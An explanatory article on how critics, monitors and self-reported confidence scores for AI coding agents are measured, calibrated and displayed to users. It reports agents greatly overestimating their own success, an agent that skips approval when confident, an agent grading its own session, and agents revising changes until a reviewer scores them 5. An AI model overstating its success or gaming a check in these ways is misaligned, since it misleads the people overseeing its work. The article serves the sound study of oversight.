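When a score tracks difficulty, rerunning the agent after a low score targets the wrong failures. Retries could fix many failures. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, differences between attempts by the same model on the same issue accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. Shi and Assunção give an example in which half the issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine out of ten failures are then on hard issues, which get low scores, but a retry fixes only 10% of them. The remaining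 failures are bad runs on easy issues. A retry would fix 90% of these, but nobody looks at them because their scores are high.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, designed a monitor that should better distinguish a bad run from a hard task. They trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same issue, and it raises no alarm during the first 20 steps, when it has the least evidence. Hiding the most recent steps from the monitor cut the share of failing runs it caught from 58.1% to 44.9% in one test, so it was using information from those steps, though they can also reveal how hard the issue is. When they restarted the agent from scratch after each alarm, the share of issues solved rose by only 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points across three models. Some false alarms discarded runs that would have succeeded, which offset part of the benefit.

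### Critics that read finished work

Most of these predictors are simple, and they read unfinished runs. A critic that scores a completed session can also use the final change, the last test results and the agent's closing message, and it may be a much more capable model. Simple predictors also do somewhat better on finished runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured within-task AUROCs of 0.587 on the dataset with 17 models and 0.656 on the one with ten attempts per task, though EarlyEval stayed below 0.58.

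In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a larger critic, with 30 billion parameters, to read finished runs and explain its verdict. It judged 78% of 43,445 test runs correctly, against a base rate of 66%, and caught 64% of the failures. All the runs came from one agent using one model, so the critic can't have improved its accuracy by recognising a stronger model, but it could have done so by recognising hard issues. Hu and Chong report only results pooled across issues. They kept all runs of each issue together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so they could use their existing runs to measure how well the critic tells good runs from bad ones on the same issue.

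Picking the best of several attempts by one model at one task is a within-task test, because the task's difficulty is the same for every attempt. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used a critic to choose among 32 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. This raised the share of problems solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. These results are good evidence that a critic of finished runs can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

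An older critic from SWE-Gym, also tested on the Flash model's runs, had a pooled AUROC of 0.776, close to the new critic's 0.783. But the attempts it chose solved only 51.2% of the problems, slightly fewer than a single attempt did. Choosing the top attempt out of 32 is a demanding test, because one bad run with a very high score can spoil the choice. Even so, the pooled figures did not indicate that the new critic would raise the solve rate by ten points while the older one would not raise it at all.

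A critic selects better runs when it can read more of each one. Shum and colleagues varied the critic's maximum input for the Max model's runs. The runs it selected solved 67.4% of the problems at 32,000 tokens, 70.6% at 64,000 and 74.4% at 256,000. Only 12.5% of the runs fitted within 32,000 tokens. The OpenHands critic was trained with a 64,000-token limit, so it may be missing some of this benefit on long runs.

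### How much of the OpenHands gain comes from the stronger model?

Wang and colleagues also tested how well their critics could pick a successful attempt from several at the same problem. They ran the OpenHands agent on SWE-bench Verified four times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four times with Claude Opus 4.5. For the headline result, they pooled all eight attempts and kept the 148 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. Picking an attempt at random solved 57.9% of these problems. Picking with the critic trained on survival and the rubric solved 73.8%, a gain of 15.9 points. Over all 500 problems, the gain would be about 4.7 points, because the choice of attempt makes no difference on the other 352.

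OpenHands gives the 73.8% and 57.9% in its announcement without mentioning that the attempts came from two models. When Wang and colleagues let the critic choose among four attempts by the same model, the gain was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Having fewer attempts doesn't explain the drop, since the critic's choice among four attempts from the mixed pool was still 14.8 points better than a random choice.

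The other critics they trained show how little the pooled AUROC reveals. The last three columns give the gain or loss compared with a random choice, in percentage points:

| Critic | Pooled AUROC on SWE-bench | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, every line must survive | 0.62 | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Rubric, half the lines are enough | 0.66 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
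| Rubric, predict the fraction | 0.62 | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| Survival without the rubric | 0.62 | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Benchmark runs only | 0.59 | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |

The second and third critics perform about the same when choosing among attempts by one model, but on the mixed pool, one gains 14.2 points and the other loses 12.3. An obvious explanation is that one tends to score Opus's runs higher and the other tends to score Sonnet's higher.

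This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often each critic chose each model, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.5 at its high-effort setting scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a lead of about 21 of the 500 problems. The lead in the OpenHands runs could have been larger or smaller, but if it was the same, all of it must come from the 148 problems with differing outcomes, where it amounts to 14.5 points. A random choice from the mixed pool does as well as the average of the two models. A critic that always picked an Opus run, but chose among those runs at random, would gain half the difference, or about 7 points, which is nearly half of the 15.9.

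A more favourable reading is also possible. Opus may have done visibly better work on many of these problems, so a critic that judged only the work would also choose Opus more often. Such a critic would have clearer differences to judge in the mixed pool, because attempts by two models differ more than attempts by one. Wang and colleagues see the gains on both models as evidence that the critic learns from the rubric to recognise failures whichever model produced them. The best way to decide between these readings is the test that Shi and Assunção used. If the critic judges the work, it should also choose correctly on problems that Sonnet solved and Opus failed.

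Most people who see a session score are looking at one model's work, so the gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points are the relevant ones. Each comes from at most 148 problems, so chance could move either gain by several points. The critic may have some ability to spot a bad run by a strong agent, but these results don't establish it.

### A test for a team's own score

A team can find out whether its own critic detects bad runs or only hard tasks by having the agent attempt the same tasks several times. The tasks should come from the team's own work, and each attempt should start from a fresh copy of the code with the same model and settings. The team can then use hidden tests, or a reviewer who can't see the score, to judge which attempts succeeded. If users see the score only at the end of a session, the critic should score complete sessions in the test. If they see it during the work, the critic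 should score each session after fixed numbers of steps. Testing a monitor "a quarter of the way through" gives it information about the run's final length, which alone raised one monitor's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63 in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' tests.

The number of attempts matters because only tasks with both successes and failures are useful. When two models attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each, 35% to 41% of the tasks had mixed outcomes. At that rate, 50 tasks with ten attempts each would give about 20 such tasks. By the formula Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give for chance variation, a test of that size could reliably detect a within-task AUROC only if it were about 0.62 or higher and successes and failures were evenly split. A smaller test could easily miss a weak but real ability to tell successes from failures, so a result near 0.50 should come with a margin of error.

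The report on the critic should give the within-task AUROC alongside the pooled AUROC and w. It should also give the pooled AUROC of a score that the team builds without using the run, from the text of the request, the project and the model's usual success rate. Session length is worth adding as a separate comparison, since Shi and Assunção's predictors were not significantly better than a score based only on the model's identity and the number of steps so far.

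This comparison also works on ordinary sessions, where each task is run only once. OpenHands, for example, could train a second critic on the same segments but give it only the user's request and basic facts about the project and model. If that critic also reached 0.69, the record of what the agent did would have added nothing to the ranking.

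## What a displayed probability tells the user

A critic can rank sessions well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Shum and colleagues trained versions of their critic on the same amount of data but with different mixes of successful and failed runs, and tested them on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The version trained on equal numbers of successes and failures had an AUROC (a measure of ranking) of 0.734, and the version trained on eight failures for every success had 0.738. But the first version's probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average, and the second's by 54.

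The training mix probably explains much of that difference. A critic trained on one success in every nine runs learns to predict success about 11% of the time, while the Max agent solved 67% of the problems. The mix can't explain everything, because the version trained on four failures per success was better calibrated than the one trained on two. Either version could help a user decide which sessions to read first, but a user who takes "20%" to mean one chance in five would throw away a lot of good work with the second.

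### Two measures of calibration error

Those averages are expected calibration errors, or ECE. To compute the ECE, a tester sorts sessions into groups by score, often ten groups of equal width. In each group g, the tester compares the average score s with the share f that succeeded, and then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of sessions n out of the total N:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |s_g − f_g|

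The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each session's score p and its outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. Recall the ten sessions from the first section, where four of the five sessions scored at 80% succeeded and two of the five at 40%. These are the results for that critic and for the two altered versions:

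| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 99% and 95% | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 60% for every session | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the gaps are 19 points (99% against 80%) and 55 points (95% against 40%), which average 37. For the Brier score, the six successes add almost nothing, the failure at 99% adds 0.98, and the three failures at 95% add 0.90 each. The total is 3.69, or 0.37 per session, which matches the average gap only by coincidence.

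ECE gives a perfect result to the third critic, which can't tell one session from another. The Brier score does separate it from the first. If a share f of a group succeeds and every session in the group has the score s, the group's average penalty is

f(1 − f) + (s − f)²

The second term measures the error in the stated percentage and is zero only when s equals f. The first term shrinks when the critic sorts successes and failures into different groups. Always displaying the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.24 for these ten sessions, so a critic with a higher Brier score is worse than no critic.

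Small tests exaggerate expected calibration error (ECE). In a group of ten sessions that each have a 60% chance of success, the observed success rate will differ from 60% by about 12 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated critic would appear to have an error.

### What a pass from the OpenHands critic means

OpenHands does not appear to have published a calibration curve, which plots the success rate against the score, for its critic. The paper by Wang and colleagues and OpenHands' announcement, model card and user documentation contain no such curve, expected calibration error (ECE) or Brier score. Wang and colleagues describe the critic's scores as better calibrated than those of a version trained without the rubric, because it needed an average of 1.35 attempts to get one that scored above 50%, compared with 1.76. But any critic that gives higher scores will accept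 an attempt sooner, even if its scores are poorly calibrated, and one that gave every attempt 99% would always accept the first.

Their other results on real segments allow a rougher check. The critic's precision, the share of passing segments that succeeded, was 0.60. Its recall, the share of successful segments that passed, was 0.87. The base rate must be about 0.54, because that was the precision of other critics that passed every segment or nearly every one. So of 100 segments, 54 succeed, and 47 of those pass (0.87 × 54). If 47 is 60% of all the passes, 78 segments pass:

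| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 47 | 31 | 78 |
| Fail | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Without a score, the user could expect a segment to succeed 54% of the time. A pass raises that to 60%, and a fail lowers it to about 32%. A fail is therefore worth some attention, but the user learns very little from a pass, and most segments pass. Of the 46 failures, 31 were marked as passes, so a user who reads only the segments marked as fails misses two thirds of the failures.

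Because the inputs are rounded to two decimals, the 32% could be anywhere from 30% to 35%. Only about 235 test segments got a fail, so chance could move the figure by another six points either way.

These figures also hold only at the paper's pass threshold, which Wang and colleagues don't state for this test. The 50% comes from their experiment on stopping early. By default, the product sends work back if it scores below 60%. Example code from OpenHands uses 70%, with a comment that a higher threshold makes repeated attempts more likely and so demonstrates the feature better. Fewer segments would pass at a higher threshold, but without a calibration curve users can't tell how many of those would succeed.

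The label "success likelihood" is also imprecise, because the score predicts whether every line the agent wrote will survive until the merge. A user could easily read 60% as the chance that the bug is fixed, which may be higher or lower.

### Correcting the percentages

A team that knows the outcomes of enough sessions can correct a critic's percentages without retraining it. The commonest method, temperature scaling, converts each score p into log-odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts back:

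z = ln(p / (1 − p))

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0% and 100%. The team picks the T that gives the lowest total logarithmic penalty on sessions it kept out of training. The OpenHands critic's training used the same penalty.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, applied this to a small critic that predicts whether an agent will fail, mostly at answering questions. They fitted a separate temperature for each of the three models that ran the agent. The last column gives what a raw score of 95% turns into:

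| Agent's model | ECE before | ECE after | T | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.245 | 0.136 | 2.27 | 79% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.355 | 0.150 | 8.81 | 58% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 1.05 | 94% |

For GLM, the critic had an AUROC of 0.966, but its percentages were off by 36 points. A raw score of 95% needs very different corrections for different agent models, so a product that lets users switch models can't rely on a single temperature. After correction, the percentages for all three models were still off by 13 to 15 points.

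Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, because dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number leaves them in the same order. In the ten sessions, no temperature would move the failure at 80% below the two successes at 40%. The order can change only between agents with different temperatures. For example, a raw 90% for GLM becomes 56%, while a raw 70% for MiniMax becomes 69%.

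Correcting the scores also changes how many of them exceed a given threshold. With GLM's temperature, a raw score must be above 97% to stay above 60% after correction. Vasudev and colleagues had their critic intervene when its predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, and the correction reduced interventions by 71% for GLM. If OpenHands corrected its percentages, it would also have to reconsider its default threshold of 60%.

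Temperature scaling leaves a score of 50% unchanged. If most sessions fail but the critic gives most of them 80%, temperature scaling can lower those scores towards 50% but never below it. Platt scaling can lower them further because it also adds a constant. It replaces the log-odds z with az + b, and the team fits both a and b.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of the same model's success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the raw estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, which Platt scaling can't raise. With such a weak signal, the corrected estimates were probably all close to 35%, the share of tasks the agent solved. They would be well calibrated but of little use for choosing which work to check.

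### When the base rate changes

A correction fits the sessions it came from. Suppose a critic is well calibrated while 54% of sessions succeed, and then a better agent raises the success rate to 80%. If the evidence in each session is as strong as before, the correct odds are

new odds = displayed odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

where the odds are p / (1 − p). The base odds rise from 1.17 to 4, a factor of 3.4. A displayed 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 5.1, so it should read about 84%. The same formula works for a fall in the base rate, for example when users start to hand over harder tasks:

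| Displayed score | If 30% now succeed | If 54% still succeed | If 80% now succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 15% | 32% | 62% |
| 60% | 35% | 60% | 84% |
| 80% | 59% | 80% | 93% |

If the agent's success rate rises but the displayed probabilities stay the same, the user wastes time on sessions that look doubtful but are mostly fine. A fall in the success rate is worse for oversight, because a session displayed as 60% likely to succeed is then more likely to fail than succeed.

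The condition about the evidence may not hold. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stronger models' failures looked more like their successes, so a better agent could both raise the base rate and weaken the evidence. The correct values, including those for low-scoring sessions, would then be closer to 80% than the values in the last column.

The base rate also varies between kinds of work, as it does at OpenAI. A critic that doesn't fully recognise the difference can be well calibrated overall but give scores that are too low for work that usually succeeds and too high for work that usually fails. The overall ECE can hide this because the two errors cancel within each group of scores. A team should therefore check calibration separately for each common kind of task.

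The OpenHands critic may have a mismatch of this sort. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues count 3,673 real segments whose code survived in full, which is 69% of the 5,349 with a survival label. In the test set, about 54% succeeded. If both figures use the same definition, at least 72% of the labelled training segments must have succeeded, and a critic that learned that rate would score segments like those in the test set too high. Its training also included benchmark runs, which could offset some of the error.

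### Asking the agent for its own estimate

An agent can state its own chance of success, so developers don't have to build a critic. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on coding tasks. They gave the task and the finished change to a fresh agent, which used the same model as the agent that wrote the change, and asked it how likely the change was to be correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
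|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and with 100 tasks none of their AUROCs is clearly better than chance. Newer models have replaced them and may judge their own work better.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by telling the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, an unsuccessful change added a field to the list of data a search should fetch. The ordinary reviewer called this consistent with similar fields and gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

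This instruction cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so the agent became more pessimistic but no better at spotting bad work. Claude's fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, which would suggest it got better at telling the two apart, though the difference could be due to chance.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful as warnings. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A falling estimate would therefore have given a user little reason to stop the agent.

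A smaller study, of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested whether low stated confidence can identify decisions a person should review. Low confidence was a meaningful signal on structured question answering but had little value on SWE-bench Verified.

A separate predictor can do better than the agent's own statement, at least on questions with definite answers. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, recorded the probability that the agent's model gave to each token as it wrote. They summarised each run in 48 statistics, such as how these probabilities changed from step to step, and fitted a simple formula that turns the statistics into a chance of success. They compared it with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

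| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The predictor ranks answers noticeably better on the first two sets. On HLE, the calibration error almost disappears but the ranking hardly improves, so most of the gain there must come from learning that the agent usually fails. Zhang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on the token probabilities from the agent's last step, which left an ECE of 0.436 on HLE. This is about what one would expect, since the method can't move scores below 50% and few answers are right.

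Training can also improve the agent's estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it for a low Brier penalty against the eventual outcome. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

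Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement comes from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always stating 5.7% would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. Ranking improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But the agents had learned to recognise which tasks they would fail, and showed no detectable improvement at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

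These AUROCs aren't comparable with the OpenHands critic's 0.69 because the tasks and definitions of success differ. A team choosing between a critic and the agent's own estimate should record both on the same sessions. It can then correct both with Platt scaling and compare their Brier scores with that of the base rate.

### From outcomes to a number on the screen

The first decision is which event the percentage should predict. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent on real issues from open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but when METR's staff read a sample of its changes, none was ready to merge. A score calibrated on tests could therefore be accurate at 38% even if every change needed more editing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) followed this up with actual maintainers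 as the reviewers. If users want to know whether they can merge a change without further work, reviewers have to judge that, and the score should be labelled as a prediction of it.

The team should draw the sessions for review at random from all scored sessions, including those that users abandoned or that produced no pull request. Reviewers should not see the score. Merge decisions by users who did see it are poor evidence, because a high score may persuade them to merge, which makes the score look more accurate than it is.

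About 100 judged sessions in a band of scores, such as 60% to 80%, are enough to estimate that band's success rate to within ten percentage points, so five bands would need 500. Platt scaling can work with fewer because it fits only two numbers, and Zhang and colleagues' predictor worked with 100 to 400 labelled runs. The team should fit the correction on some of the judged sessions and measure the ECE and Brier score on the rest.

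Refitting should depend more on changes in the product than on a fixed schedule. A new agent model, a new critic or a new group of users can each make the old correction wrong immediately, and OpenHands warns users that its critic's default models and scoring behaviour may change. Between changes, 50 freshly judged sessions a month would measure the base rate to within about 14 points, enough to notice a rise from 54% to 80%. Watching the distribution of scores for drift, as Wang and colleagues recommend, wouldn't be enough by itself. If the OpenHands critic kept passing 87% of successes and 68% of failures, the same rise would move the share of passing segments only from 78% to 83%.

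When a band has few judged sessions, a range is better than a single number, which would overstate how precisely the success rate is known. If 12 of 20 judged sessions in a band succeeded, the success rate for sessions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. Hathidara found that among the most confident tenth of steps, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, and recommends treating them as one band. A product could do this by showing "above 90%" instead of 93% or 98%.

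Sometimes it is better to show no number. Bernstein's *Empirical confidence from outcome history* documents an open-source tool that calculates confidence from recorded outcomes and can return an empty value instead of a number, with a setting for the minimum number of samples. A product should likewise hide a critic's score while the team has too few outcomes for a new agent model, or when the outcomes don't cover that kind of session, such as a question about existing code. If the corrected scores for a kind of task all lie within a few points of its base rate, the product can state that rate once, for example "about half of these changes need more work", and leave individual sessions unscored.

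## Choosing what to show, when and to whom

Even an accurate score can mislead a user who misunderstands what it describes. Four companies that rate agents' work have made very different choices about what to rate and when. OpenHands turns its critic on by default for command-line users who get their models through its service, but users of Agent Canvas, its graphical interface, must enable it themselves.

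Devin, Cognition's coding agent, can rate its own confidence as green, yellow or red. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced these ratings at the start of a session, after the agent makes a plan and whenever it answers a question about the code. Devin can also rate tickets, the written requests for work in trackers such as Linear and Jira, before anyone starts a session. Cognition's current guide to planning a backlog uses the colours for tickets, but it is unclear whether Devin still shows them during sessions. Cognition's *Session Insights* describes a separate analysis after the session, with a list of problems, a timeline and a rewritten version of the user's prompt. Devin now produces the full analysis automatically for large sessions and on request for smaller ones.

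Greptile, an automated reviewer, gives each pull request a confidence score from 0 to 5. DX, which sells measurements of how software teams work, rates finished agent sessions from 1 to 5. Its *Agent Experience Score* averages three ratings: whether the goal was clear at the start (requirements), whether the developer's later messages helped (steering), and whether the task kept to a useful size (scope).

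| Display | Who produces it | What it claims to measure | When it appears | Who sees it | Evidence with it | Action it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands percentage | A separate critic | Likelihood of success | After the agent sends a message or finishes | The user | Issue labels with probabilities | Check the work or send it back |
| Cognition's ticket colours | The agent | Confidence that it can do the task | Before the work | Anyone who can read the ticket | Relevant files, a plan, open questions | Start, answer questions or assign a person |
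| Cognition's Session Insights | An automated analysis | Problems and their impact | After the session | People who open the session | Timeline and explanations | Improve the next prompt or the setup |
| Greptile score | An automated reviewer | Readiness to merge | On the pull request | The author and reviewers | Comments on specific lines, suggested fixes | Fix or merge |
| DX score | A separate model | How well people framed, guided and limited the session | After the session | Managers and developers, depending on settings | Written comments and, with permission, the transcript | Improve instructions or task size |

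The shop's date bug could get a green ticket, a 46% from the critic and a 5 from DX without contradiction, because each score measures something different. The green ticket means the agent predicted it could manage the task, the 46% reflects the critic's low confidence in the result, and the 5 means the developer's request was clear.

### Before, during or after the work

Rating a task before work starts can prevent a failed session altogether. Devin rates tickets without starting on them, so a team can have its whole backlog rated and give Devin only the green tickets. Yellow means Devin has specific questions, and red means a human engineer should probably do the task. The questions may be more useful than the colour. If Devin had asked the shop's developer where else the late-evening date appears, the invoices might have come up before it wrote any code.

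But a rating at this stage can only reflect the task and the agent's plan, because there is no work to judge yet. It can also rise without success becoming more likely. Cognition tells developers they can raise Devin's confidence by answering its questions, but the answers don't help with a problem Devin never asked about. Teams can also have a green label start the work automatically, so nobody has to read the rating.

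Devin 2.1 also used confidence to decide when to ask for approval. It waited for the user if it was unsure about its plan or had been told to wait, and otherwise went ahead. This interrupts the user less, but it removes a check when the agent is confident and wrong. That may happen often, since all three models in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues greatly overestimated their own success.

A score shown during a run could help the user stop a bad run early. The OpenHands critic is fast enough to score every action, but by default it runs only when the agent sends a message or finishes. OpenHands recommends keeping that setting if conversations become slow. The weak evidence for early scores is a better reason to keep it. After five steps, the monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested could barely tell failing runs from successful ones on the same task.

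Written reasons are more useful than a number at this point, because the user can check them immediately. Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (2025) announced that Jules users could watch the critic evaluate code step by step. Following each evaluation takes attention, though, and someone with ten sessions open can't follow them all.

The best time to show a score that helps users decide what to check is after the agent has finished and before anyone merges the change. The most evidence is available by then, and the user can still reject the work. Greptile scores pull requests at this stage and skips drafts by default, so a change doesn't get a low score just for being unfinished. Session Insights and the DX score can also arrive before the merge, but they are mainly for improving later sessions.

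### Do green sessions succeed more often?

Cognition said its ratings were "highly correlated with task success" and that green sessions were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request. It gave no sample size, merge rates or method, and no figure for yellow sessions. It didn't say which of a session's several ratings it had counted.

A ratio of two is compatible with very different ratings. If there are as many green sessions as red ones, and yellow ones are left aside, these are some of the possibilities:

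| Green sessions merged | Red sessions merged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.71 |

In the top row, 90% of the green sessions fail, so green would be a poor reason to skip checking. In the bottom row, 20% of the green sessions fail, compared with 60% of the red ones. That row has the same success rates as the critic in the ten-session example.

Task difficulty alone could also produce the ratio. Suppose that 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones end in a merge, whatever their colour. If 90% of green sessions and 20% of red ones are on easy tasks, the merge rates are 56% and 28%. A rating that tracks only difficulty would still help a team choose tickets, because difficulty is most of what it wants to know before the work starts. The rating becomes a problem if a user relies on having seen green when deciding how carefully to read the finished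 change.

Users' reactions could produce the same ratio even if the colours contained no information. Suppose every session would have a 50% chance of a merge if the user saw it through, but users abandon half of the red sessions because of the colour. The merge rates are then 50% for green and 25% for red. Devin's clarifying questions could have a similar effect. If Cognition counted the last rating in each session, the green group would include sessions that started yellow or red but whose users took the trouble to answer, while the red group would include sessions whose users had lost interest.

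Selection can also make the ratings look less informative than they are. A team that gives Devin a ticket despite its red rating may know something that makes the task easier than it looks, which would raise the merge rate for red tickets.

Cognition could distinguish between these explanations by rating a random sample of sessions at the start, hiding those ratings from users, and publishing the merge rate and number of sessions for each colour. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would show whether ratings made later in a session reflect how the work is going. The published ratio dates from May 2025 and may not apply to today's Devin.

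### A number, a colour or a named issue

A percentage is the easiest display to test, because a team can compare it with outcomes. Colours are less precise, but Cognition attaches an action to each one, so users don't have to work out what to do about a score of 60%. Users do have to remember what the colours mean in each display. On a ticket, red means a person should do the task. In the timeline of an earlier version of Cognition's *Session Insights*, red marked a high-impact issue and green marked "value provided". A task could therefore have a green ticket and many red marks in its timeline.

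A score out of five can combine several things that a user would want to know separately. Greptile bases its score on the number and severity of the issues it finds, the complexity of the change and how well the code fits the project's usual patterns, so a 3 could mean one serious bug or a complicated change with several small faults. DX's average has the same weakness, since a session rated 5, 5 and 2 gets 4.0, and so does one rated 4 three times. DX also displays the three ratings, so users can see that the session with the 2 had a problem with scope.

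Greptile's *The code reviewer that catches real bugs* promises that users can see "at a glance" how safe a change is to merge. But Greptile warns in its documentation that a score of 3 on a payments feature is more serious than a 3 on an internal script, so users have to consider the possible harm as well as the score. If both changes have a 20% chance of a fault, and a fault would take 100 hours of work to deal with in payments but one hour in the script, the expected work is 20 hours for payments and 12 minutes for the script.

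Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* rates quality and risk separately. This beta feature can approve a change without a human reviewer, but only if the change scores 5 out of 5 and its risk level is within a limit the team sets. It never approves changes to certain areas, including billing, login systems and database migrations. Separate ratings for quality and risk are a good idea for any display because they show users which one calls for caution.

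Even so, the risk level applies to the change the agent made, which may not be the one it should have made. In the shop, the correction to the invoices might count as billing and require a human reviewer. The first, incomplete fix touched only the order list, so it could count as a small, low-risk change. Greptile also checks the rest of the code and might find the second copy of the faulty conversion. If it didn't, the incomplete fix could pass without anyone reading it. A 5 is also weaker evidence if the agent kept revising its change until it got one, and Greptile offers tools for doing this.

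Several products also name the issues they find. Greptile attaches its comments to specific lines, with a severity badge and often a suggested fix. According to Cognition's account of its own use of Devin, its review tool labels possible bugs by confidence level. Microsoft's SRE Agent, which investigates faults in running cloud services rather than writing code, gives a written assessment instead of a score. The assessment lists what went well and badly, with evidence and a timeline of up to eight milestones. Users can rate it as helpful or not.

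Users' responses to named issues are also better evidence about the reviewer than a merge is, because each response concerns one claim. Cognition's *2026* (2026), its release notes for the year, describes a November feature that shows how many of a reviewer's findings people or agents fixed, rejected or ignored. But a high share of fixed findings may show only that the agent acted on them, because Devin can fix findings automatically.

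For someone with many sessions to check, a short score with the issues one click away, as in OpenHands, is a reasonable compromise.

### Rating the instructions instead of the code

The DX score is easy to misread because it rates a coding session but doesn't measure the quality of the code. In the shop, the developer made one clear request and the agent kept to it, so DX's model could reasonably give that session a top score even though the invoices were still wrong. Another developer might start with a vague request, correct the agent six times and end up with excellent code but a low score. DX tells customers not to use the score to grade code quality or rank employees.

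A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the developer gave poor instructions, either. A session can have many corrections because the request was vague, because the agent is weak, or because the user checks its work carefully. Cognition advises users that a high message count can mean the first prompt needed more detail. It used to class any session with more than 20 user messages as XL, a size it flags as unhealthy, however little computing the session used. A developer who supervised an agent closely could therefore make a session look worse. Cognition has since removed messages from the calculation, which is better for oversight because a score that falls when people intervene gives them a reason to intervene less.

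The choice of rater also matters. When DX launched its score, the agent rated its own session. DX's *Introducing Agent Experience* justified this by saying that "you can ask the agent directly". This meant that an agent that had failed also judged whether the developer's instructions were at fault. DX now uses a separate model, which removes this conflict but makes old and new scores hard to compare.

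DX's descriptions of the rubric also differ. The documentation lists requirements, steering and scope, while *Introducing AI Code Insights* lists clarity, actionability, fidelity and efficiency. Older sessions can keep ratings from earlier rubrics, so a manager who sees a change in ratings between two periods should first check that the same rubric applied in both.

### The user or the manager

The user can act on a single score immediately and often has information that the critic lacks, such as a change of plan. Managers can more easily see patterns. DX's *Agent effectiveness* describes a report with the average score, its trend, the spread of scores and a breakdown by team. If one team's requirements ratings stay low for months, a better ticket template may help more than advice about any single session. But teams differ in their tasks and code, so a lower average doesn't prove that a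 team uses agents less effectively.

The customer's settings determine whether a manager can see individual results. DX's *Individual contributor metrics* lists options from everyone to nobody, and a company can let developers read only the transcripts of their own sessions. A score that DX says is not for ranking employees can therefore appear beside an employee's name. An early-access feature hides results for groups of fewer than three people and turns off individual metrics even for administrators. It doesn't automatically cover reports that customers build with their own database queries.

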